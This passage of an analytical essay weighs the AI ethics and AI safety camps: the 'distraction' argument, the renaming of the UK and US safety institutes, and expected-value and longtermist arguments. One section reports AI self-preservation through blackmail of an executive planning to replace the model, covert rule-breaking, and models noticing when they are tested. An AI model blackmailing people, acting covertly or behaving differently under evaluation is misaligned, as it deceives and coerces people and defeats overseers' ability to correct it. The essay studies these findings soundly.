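The distraction argument combines claims about public concern, research effort, money and lawmaking, and a result about one is little evidence about the others. A survey experiment can test whether people worry less about bias after reading about extinction. Finding out whether research has suffered requires knowing what the people now studying catastrophes would otherwise have worked on. A shrinking share of ethics papers isn't enough, since the number of such papers could still be growing. The claim about money requires evidence that funders moved grants from present harms to future ones, and the claim about lawmaking requires evidence that a bill on present harms failed because legislators were busy with future ones.

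Blake Richards and three other AI researchers gave the most explicit account of how distraction might work. They wrote in Noema magazine in 2023 that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. They were worried about distraction from climate change and nuclear war, but the mechanism would apply to biased algorithms too. It would operate mostly in newsrooms and parliaments, where front-page space and session time are limited.

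### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence concerns individual opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

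They assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

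People rated immediate harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. Their main worries included bias, misinformation and job losses. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. The rating scale may not be able to capture how much worse extinction would be.

The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on opinions about immediate harms, with p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses in brackets. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that an effect isn't due to chance.

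| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven effects is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. The p-value missed the usual threshold by only 0.001, which is too little to justify dismissing the result. A better reason for doubt is that the effect didn't recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one from each category. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so Study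 3 didn't test whether the effect would recur among British people.

Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading of their results. There are even hints in the results that fearing one danger makes people more afraid of other dangers.

The experiments can't show how talk of catastrophe affects budgets or laws, though. They added alarming headlines to people's reading without removing any others, whereas a newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about benefit fraud algorithms. Participants could also say they were very worried about everything, while a finance ministry has to divide a fixed sum. And legislators listen to lobbyists and party leaders as well as voters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, makes a similar distinction. It treats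 the experiments as evidence against the distraction of individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, publicly withdrew his support for the distraction argument. When the experiments appeared, he wrote that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument's predictions had been wrong both about individual opinions and about the coalitions that lobby for policies. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other despite being unwilling to work together.

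### Attention and money since 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from a late-2023 review by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side. Grunewald compared attention to present harms before and after that spring's burst of publicity about extinction. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and most of the field's organisations increased. Several prominent critics, including Emily Bender and Narayanan himself, gained Twitter followers faster than before.

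Grunewald also tried to estimate how searches for existential risk affected other searches, controlling for general interest in AI. A one standard deviation increase in searches for existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, but a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and 0.1 in searches for AI ethics. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald called this weak evidence because other factors surely influenced the searches.

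The critics also kept receiving grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also renewed its support for Gebru's research institute with a larger annual sum. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest. However, these decisions came within months of the publicity, and a foundation may take longer than that to change its priorities.

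Later figures are scarce. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give ordinary people more influence over the technology. On the other side, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of the case for existential risk, states that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million in 2024 to work on that risk. The year is wrong, since Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made the gift in 2021 and Politico drew attention to it in 2024.

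One donor gave a single safety organisation more than ten foundations together promised for the public interest programme, so critics have good reason to complain about unequal resources. But that doesn't show that anyone diverted money from them. The gift came two years before the public quarrel, from a cryptocurrency fortune that would probably not have gone to algorithmic fairness otherwise.

Companies have cut both ethics and safety teams. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, while hurrying OpenAI's models into its products. OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said on leaving that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Commercial pressure is a simpler explanation for both decisions than rivalry between the two fields.

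### How the safety institutes lost "safety"

There is less evidence about lawmakers than either side's confidence suggests. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by American state committees on AI, notes that little is known about what policymakers consider when they legislate. But both governments that founded AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit changed them in 2025 and explained why.

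When Rishi Sunak set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he promised that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's social effects, was among the specialists who objected, as reported in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

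The government kept the harms that police and intelligence agencies deal with, including fraud and images of child abuse, and dropped discrimination. Fraud and images of child abuse are present harms, so the government did not simply choose the future over the present. Kyle also kept the possibility of AI escaping control. His written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), cited Yoshua Bengio's international report for the warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

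Kyle gave two reasons for dropping bias. One was that his department dealt with it elsewhere, for example through its Fairness Innovation Challenge. That programme offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, while the taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million. The other, given in a letter to a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament, 2025), was that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body. If he meant the public's worries about AI, the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against his claim, because their participants put bias near the top of their concerns.

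The American changes went further. On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which demanded AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American safety institute, revised its agreement with outside researchers. Genevieve Smith (2025), citing Wired, wrote that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the researchers and told them to reduce "ideological bias".

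In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given were cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, not discrimination or loss of control.

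### What pushed bias aside?

If talk of existential risk had caused these changes, work on existential risk should have gained while work on bias lost, but in 2025 the United States government turned against both. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He also rejected "ideological bias" and an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". FedScoop's *Kratsios* quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying in July that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and lost its way by running "x-risk evals". Excessive worry about extinction therefore does not explain why these officials neglected discrimination.

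A third political force explains the American record better. It wanted faster growth, fewer rules and an end to what it considered left-wing ideology. Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name similarly in an opinion piece, arguing that speed and competitiveness had displaced both long-term risk reduction and public accountability.

But the two fields didn't lose equally. The government's July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its guidance on AI risk. (Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, pointed out that the guidance didn't specifically mention misinformation.) The plan also called for a research programme on controlling models and on interpretability, meaning how they work inside, on the grounds that the armed forces can't rely on systems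 they don't understand. Technical safety research could find a new sponsor by presenting itself as a way to make weapons and intelligence tools reliable, but fairness research had no such option because the government regarded it as propaganda.

The British case supports the critics more, since concern about rogue models outlasted concern about bias there. Kyle said that the new name reflected priorities the institute's staff had "always focussed" on. If so, Sunak's promise about social harms had never meant much, and the emphasis on extreme risks in 2023 may have made bias easy to drop two years later. This is a plausible form of distraction, and the institute's budgets and hiring from 2023 to 2025 could confirm or refute it.

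Economic growth and diplomacy may still explain more of the renaming than talk of extinction does. Fortune (2025) noted that it came days after Vance's speech at a summit whose declaration both Britain and the United States refused to sign. Kyle announced the change along with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to support economic growth. The timing suggests American influence but doesn't prove it, and a government that wanted to please Washington would have had reason to avoid the subject of bias regardless of what anyone had said about extinction.

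American officials have since returned to some of the risks they had played down. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. The timing suggests that the break-ins persuaded officials after years of warnings had failed to. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

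The institutions have not recovered much. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", and the testing centre now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. The government had adopted a term favoured by existential risk researchers while weakening the body meant to study that risk.

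### Do present harms distract from catastrophe?

Some people in AI safety make the reverse accusation, that arguments about bias and offensive chatbots use up the time available for preventing a catastrophe, and that the word "safety" now makes conservatives think of censorship. This accusation needs the same kinds of evidence as the original one, but there is even less evidence for it.

The article by Hoes and Gilardi reports how headlines about existential risk affected people's worry about immediate harms, but not how headlines about immediate harms affected worry about existential risk. The two effects could differ. An informal survey asked people about both subjects in different orders and found that thinking about either one didn't reduce concern about the other, but its 82 participants were too few to rule out a modest effect.

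Funding patterns don't support this accusation any more than they support the original one. Ford and MacArthur have long funded work on civil rights and social justice, and there is little reason to think they would have paid for alignment research if nobody had complained about biased algorithms. A trade-off is more likely within company safety teams, where the same engineers may have to choose between reducing slurs and studying deception, but companies don't publish how those engineers divide their time.

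Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the best evidence for the reverse accusation, that attention to other harms can get in the way of laws about catastrophe. He argued that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous, so he used more ordinary risks as a reason to reject a law about catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues count the veto as evidence that existential risk doesn't dominate politics. The veto only partly supports the reverse accusation, because Newsom also worried about burdening California's AI companies, and he signed a milder law on catastrophic risk a year later.

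As for the word "safety", Lutnick's complaint about censorship does suggest that he associated the institute with policing speech. But Kratsios objected specifically to existential risk evaluations, so at least one senior official disliked them independently of the fairness debate.

Grunewald came to think the question of distraction unimportant, because people call a risk a distraction when they already believe it is small. This view implies that agreement about the size of the risks would end the dispute. It would probably end most of it, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill would still have to choose whom to protect first, and people who agree on every probability can disagree about that.

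## How to weigh present harms against future risks

Choosing whom to protect first means comparing harms that are happening now with a disaster that may never happen. People in AI safety usually compare them by expected value, multiplying how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability. Many critical ethicists doubt that anyone knows the probabilities, and some think multiplication is the wrong way to decide what people owe one another.

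### Counting only people now alive

The simplest version of the argument leaves out future generations:

1. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone alive, which is about 8 billion people.
2. Some affordable measure would make this slightly less likely.
3. A small chance of saving many people is worth as much as saving a proportionally smaller number for certain.
4. If two measures cost the same, it is better to choose the one with the higher expected value.

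Suppose a measure cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, the measure would save 800,000 lives in expectation, although it would most likely save nobody. If the estimated risk reduction is a thousand times too high, the expected number of lives saved falls to 800.

Now suppose that the same money would certainly protect 100,000 people from a lesser injustice, such as wrongly losing a welfare benefit. To compare the two, we have to judge how bad the injustice is. If a typical death takes 40 years of life from a person, protecting these people does more good whenever the injustice is worse for each victim than the loss in the last column.

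| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Injustice must be worse than losing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | 320 years of life, more than anyone has |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | 32 years |
| 0.0001 | 8,000 | about 3 years |
| 0.00001 | 800 | about 4 months |

The result depends on how much the measure reduces the risk and on how many lost years of life an injustice is equivalent to. A delayed payment is not as bad as losing three years of life, but a family's ruin by the Dutch tax authority may well be. The risk reduction matters even more, because nobody can measure it and reasonable people can disagree about it by a factor of a thousand.

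Governments already use this sort of reasoning for road safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. If the package cuts the risk over ten years by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it heavily for arriving ten years later reduces it to $646 billion, which is still more than the package's cost of less than $400 billion.

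About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the case doesn't depend on longtermism. However, the estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement, not a measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if the true figure were below about 0.06 points, though on the assumptions they consider most realistic, the benefits are 20 times the cost. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI.

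### Adding future generations

Longtermists add that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be a great many of them. On these premises, extinction would be far worse than 8 billion deaths. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. Extinction is different because it would leave no survivors.

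Bostrom (2013) argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that even small reductions in existential risk have "enormous expected value". If Earth holds a billion people at any given time for the next billion years, about 10<sup>16</sup> people will live in the future. Cutting the risk of losing those lives by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

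In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to show that such results hold under more cautious assumptions. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. Their main estimate is 10<sup>24</sup> future beings, including people on other planets and conscious computer programs. On that estimate, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving a trillion lives. With only 10<sup>14</sup> future people, all on Earth, it still does as much good as saving 100. Spending $100 on mosquito nets against malaria saves 0.025 lives, at about $4,000 a life.

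The comparison depends heavily on whether future people count. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same assumptions give 80,000 lives per $1 billion, or $12,500 a life, and mosquito nets save lives for less money. Even that overstates the benefit of AI safety work, because many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. Counting only present people can therefore justify spending serious money on preventing catastrophe, but with a probability as low as 0.1%, it doesn't show that this is the best use of the money.

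The longtermist version also justifies more than most people would accept. Shulman and Thornley note that it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. No democratic government could keep such a policy. Greaves and MacAskill raise a related problem, the choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. They consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply that a society with a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe isn't in that position, since people wear seat belts against smaller risks. They admit that this is less convincing for an individual donor, whose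 contribution might change the odds by one in ten billion.

### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but disputes how longtermists calculate the value of reducing risk. He first objects that Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives assumes a cut in the total risk over a billion years. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. A reduction that looks tiny would therefore require an enormous improvement in safety. Millions of later generations would have to maintain that improvement, and people today can do little about the risk in the year 5000.

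Thorstad also argues that surviving one danger doesn't remove the others. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to last only about five centuries, so preventing a catastrophe now saves a few centuries rather than a million years. Assuming 10 billion lives per century, cutting this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 0.0001 × 10 billion ÷ 0.2, or 5 million lives, by Thorstad's formula. With Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population, the same cut would save 10 billion. Thorstad's formula also makes each reduction in risk less valuable in a more dangerous world. If the risk were 1% per century, the same cut would save 100 million lives.

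Finally, birth rates are falling almost everywhere, though longtermists often assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women eventually average 1.66 children and no more than 20 to 30 billion people are born after today. The 0.01-point cut then saves at most 3 million lives. With these corrections, counting future generations makes preventing extinction a few times more valuable than counting only people now alive, rather than thousands or trillions of times.

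Longtermists can reply that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall and stay low. Thorstad doubts this, but an expected value has to include possibilities that one doubts. If there is a 1% chance that humanity survives the danger and lasts a million years with 10 billion lives per century, that possibility alone raises the value of the cut to 100 million lives. The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes most of the value depend on a guess about the next million years, and a government would be unwise to base its budget on such a guess. None of Thorstad's three corrections weakens the argument about people now alive.

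### How likely is a catastrophe?

In the Noema article *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could in principle cause extinction but think it extremely unlikely. They argue that machines depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. An AI could do without people only after somebody had automated the whole supply chain, and each step would give a warning. They compare the worry to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a tiny probability decisive.

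The comparison with Pascal doesn't fit the argument about present people, which uses a finite loss of 8 billion lives. Their asteroid example also partly counts against them. They cite an asteroid strike as a low-probability danger on which society sensibly spends little. But according to Greaves and MacAskill, by 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. A modest effort against an unlikely disaster can be well worth the money. Their point about supply chains is stronger, though a warning helps only if companies and governments act on it.

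The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* notes that the charge of speculation was also made when ethicists worried about nanotechnology. Experts can be wrong about which technology will become dangerous. Bostrom put the misuse of nanotechnology first on his 2002 list, but the self-replicating robots he described still don't exist.

Surveys show what AI researchers believe, which is weaker evidence than a record of past events. In a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the median chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5%, the same as in 2022. Shulman and Thornley caution that small changes in wording produced implausibly large differences in an earlier survey. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while generalists with excellent forecasting records put it at 0.38%.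 The generalists underestimated AI's progress, giving it a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it achieved, but that doesn't show they were wrong about extinction.

The gap between these estimates matters for policy. If $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, then counting only present people, saving a life would cost $250 at a 5% risk, far less than with mosquito nets, and about $3,300 at a 0.38% risk, only slightly less than with nets. The 1% guess is at least as uncertain as the probabilities, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard evidence for it.

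The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the reasoning easier to inspect in a 2021 report by splitting it into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
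| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in harmful ways | 65% |
| This leads to the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These figures multiply to about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. Halving each of the original figures gives less than 0.1%, so moderate disagreement about each step can produce a very large disagreement about the conclusion.

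Thorstad disputes the middle of this argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that although power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, it doesn't follow that the agent will seek power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument requires agents that would disempower all of humanity to get what they want. The usual examples of misaligned AI, such as a program that collects keys instead of opening chests, fall far short of that. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for its experiments if it were told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It answered that it wouldn't, and gave sensible moral reasons.

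A model's answers in conversation are a poor guide to how it acts when given tools and a goal. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. In one test, a model handling a fictional firm's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and went ahead, which shows that a model can give the right moral reasons and act against them. The percentage doesn't predict behaviour in an ordinary office, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves or their goals.

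Training can reduce such behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cut covert rule-breaking by the model o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The rate may have fallen partly because the model noticed more often that it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and published in February, found that models had become better at telling tests from real use. It concluded that existing systems couldn't yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities such as working autonomously. The break-ins by Anthropic's models, which came to light that summer, are consistent with this conclusion.

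These findings make the fourth of Carlsmith's steps more credible, at least for limited kinds of power. They are much weaker evidence for the fifth, because a blackmail attempt or a break-in falls far short of disempowering humanity. A risk as low as one in a million has become hard to defend, but the measurements so far cannot distinguish a risk of 0.4% from one of 10%.

### Duties that may not fit into a sum

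Better estimates wouldn't satisfy critics who object to the method. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) presents the objection that impartial maximising conflicts with movements for social justice, and adds that "ethics is about more than doing the math". On this view, some duties are owed to particular people. A tax authority that has wrongly ruined a family owes that family compensation, and it can't cancel the debt by giving the money to a charity that saves more lives.

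Some philosophers also reject adding up harms across people. They would compare the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option. Without the measure against extinction, each person faces an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death. At $7 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth about $700 to an American. A family that will certainly lose its home has a much stronger complaint, however many people share the small risk. On this view, the family comes first even if the estimate of 800,000 expected lives saved is correct.

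Greaves and MacAskill answer that most moral theories allow high stakes to override minor duties, as when a government restricts ordinary freedoms in wartime. Their argument allows for serious prohibitions, such as one on torture, but they think spending money on the far future rarely violates any. Duties of repair are a possible exception, because a government wrongs its victims if it spends their compensation on AI safety. But such duties bind whoever did the wrong. They give an AI company a strong reason to compensate the people its product has harmed, but they provide much less guidance on how a foundation that has harmed nobody should spend its grants.

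In her best-known example, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness after a developer buys her building. Everyone Sandy deals with follows the law and many are kind, but rents, wages and transport combine to keep people in her position at risk of homelessness. Young called this structural injustice. She thought everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain such a process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they aren't to blame. An engineer who builds tenant-screening software already contributes to Sandy's problem, and so isn't in the position of a donor choosing freely among good causes.

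This reasoning also supports the safety side. Researchers, investors and customers who each behave normally may together sustain a race to build dangerous AI, and Young's account would make them all responsible for stopping it. Young suggested that people should consider their power, privilege, interests and capacity to act together. Those criteria help people decide who should do what, but not whether an engineer with a free year should spend it working on housing or on preventing extinction.

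Charles Mills criticised what he called ideal theory, in which philosophers imagine fair institutions and equally placed people, and so leave out the oppression that most needs explaining. He thought this omission serves those who benefit from the oppression. In *Towards a Feminist Metaethics of AI*, Siapka (2025) applies this criticism to AI ethics and asks researchers to start from people's actual experience and to consider gender, class, race and disability together. An expected-value calculation that treats humanity as 8 billion identical units looks like a clear case of what Mills criticised.

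Counting lives is only partly an ideal theory in Mills's sense. Mills accepted that every theory has to leave things out, but objected to theories that replace the real world with a better one. Counting lives leaves out a great deal without pretending that people are equal in power. However, Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone has the same chance of dying in a global catastrophe, which would be false in a famine, when the rich can buy food. Analysts can correct that assumption and keep the calculation. Non-ideal theory also requires setting priorities, since someone who begins with real injustices must still choose among them.

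The ethics of care starts from human dependence, since everyone has needed someone else's care to survive childhood. Virginia Held argues that morality should give a central place to meeting the needs of the particular people for whom we take responsibility. Joan Tronto describes care as a process in which someone notices a need, accepts responsibility, does the work, and then finds out from the person cared for whether it helped. Applied to AI, this favours people who can say whether they were helped. A moderator traumatised by violent text can tell a company whether its counselling works, but nobody can ask that of the 10<sup>24</sup> future beings in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate.

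Tronto recognised the danger that people care most for those close to them and overlook strangers with greater needs. But care may also be a reason to prevent extinction. Tronto and Berenice Fisher defined care to include everything people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible, and preventing its destruction surely qualifies. A parent who worries about extinction is probably thinking of their child, not the total number of future lives. Mogensen describes a related view on which humanity is worth conserving because it already exists and is valuable, as one might want to save an old forest without calculating how many trees it could produce. On this view, the reason to prevent extinction doesn't depend on an estimate of future population.

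### Peoples who have already lost a world

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, has written about similar stories of future collapse in the climate change debate. He argues that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Colonisation took their land, moved them to unfamiliar places and destroyed the relationships with plants and animals on which their societies depended. Stories that put the apocalypse in the future treat the present as a normal world that everyone should save, and can cast the descendants of colonisers as its protectors.

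Bostrom's 2002 paper is a clear example from AI safety of what Whyte means. Bostrom classifies the annihilation of a people, which he notes "happened to several Indian nations", as a local terminal risk, one step below an existential risk. He also describes even the worst wars and epidemics of the past as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. But for a people that lost nearly everyone, the catastrophe was not local. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) similarly argue that what people regard as the "worst case" in AI depends on their culture and their idea of intelligence.

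Human extinction would still differ from these losses because it would leave no survivors. Some of Whyte's ancestors survived, and their descendants have kept or revived languages, ceremonies and governments. Extinction would end that work too, so Indigenous peoples have as much reason as anyone to want it prevented. The criticism applies more to how people imagine catastrophe. Colonisation is a well-documented case of a technologically stronger group taking over a society, often through trade, debt and treaties that it later broke. Safety researchers who study how people might gradually lose control to AI could learn more from that history than from thought experiments about an AI that maximises paperclip production.

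### What Tegmark and Hinton said

In 2023, two prominent scientists publicly ranked extinction above discrimination. After a warning that extinction was "not something in the very distant future", Max Tegmark said that other issues "cease to even matter" once it happens. When Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton about the risks described in *Stochastic Parrots*, he replied, as Silva and Oduro quote him, that machines which surpass and replace people are "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

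Tegmark's remark resembles the reasoning in *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement. The argument is that survival should come first because a civilisation that survives can still solve its other problems. Nobody can end discrimination after extinction, but that doesn't automatically make preventing extinction the priority. People also need to be alive to vote, yet no country postpones elections until it has eliminated fatal disease. The remark supports putting extinction first only if the danger is near and likely enough, and if extra effort would reduce it. Tegmark evidently believes these conditions hold, but his remark gives no evidence that they do.

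Hinton compared threats "to humanity", and by that standard harm to one group will nearly always rank below harm to everyone. His answer is hard to dispute if it is read as a ranking of how bad the worst outcomes are. Silva and Oduro reply that anti-Blackness, with its history of slavery and colonialism, is itself a catastrophe. That is a good reason not to treat racism as a minor problem, but it doesn't show that racism is as bad as human extinction.

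The anger reflects a complaint about deferred justice. If work on discrimination has to wait until the risk of extinction is gone, it will never begin, since that risk will never reach zero, and the people wronged today will die without a remedy. Martin Luther King made a similar complaint about white moderates in 1963, writing that "wait" had "almost always meant 'Never'". Safety researchers can fairly answer that any problem without funding has to wait, including theirs, and that a catastrophe can't be remedied afterwards. The complaint is still sound against anyone who proposes to deal with extinction risk first and discrimination only afterwards, though few people defend that position in detail. Brauner and Chan, who are safety researchers, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that solving today's problems could help to prevent extinction. On the critical side, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging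 with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus.

### Where the next unit of effort does most good

Knowing which of two problems is larger doesn't settle which to work on next. Heart disease and strokes kill roughly thirty times as many people as malaria, but a donor with $4,000 can probably do more good by buying mosquito nets. For that decision, the size of a problem matters less than how much of it another $4,000 would solve, which depends on how much others are already spending and whether cheap ways to help remain.

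Greaves and MacAskill call the neglect of the far future "crucial" to their argument for longtermism. In 2020, the only large foundation with AI risk as a main concern was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill say they wouldn't be sure that longtermism still held if the world already spent a tenth of its income on protecting the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise argue that the standard case for longtermism supports only a minimal view, on which a few kinds of spending are extremely valuable at present. The standard case doesn't establish that the far future should decide nearly every choice, or that it would continue to do so after spending on it had grown much larger.

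Some work on extreme risks still looks neglected. Grey and Segerie reproduce an index from mid-2025 in which none of seven leading AI companies scored above a D for its plans to control AI at least as capable as people. The Future of Life Institute, which compiled the index, campaigns on the issue, but readers can easily check a low grade for planning against what the companies have published. Work on present harms can also bring results with few resources. *Gender Shades* needed little more than photographs and access to three commercial programs, and Microsoft and IBM soon reduced the errors it exposed.

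The best use of effort also depends on people's skills and on what others already fund. A lawyer who knows welfare law may be able to get thousands of families their money back but have nothing to offer a team studying deception in language models, and an engineer on that team might make a poor advocate for the families. A foundation that considers extinction by far the worse problem could still do more good by paying for the lawyer if the best safety projects are already funded and the families' case has no other funder. If instead the safety team is about to close for lack of funds and three charities have offered to pay the lawyer, the foundation should support the team.

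## Whose perspectives shape each field

A foundation can choose between the lawyer and the safety team only after someone has noticed both problems and convinced others that they matter. Feminist philosophers have studied for decades who gets to do this in science, and critics of AI research rely heavily on their work.

### Situated knowledge

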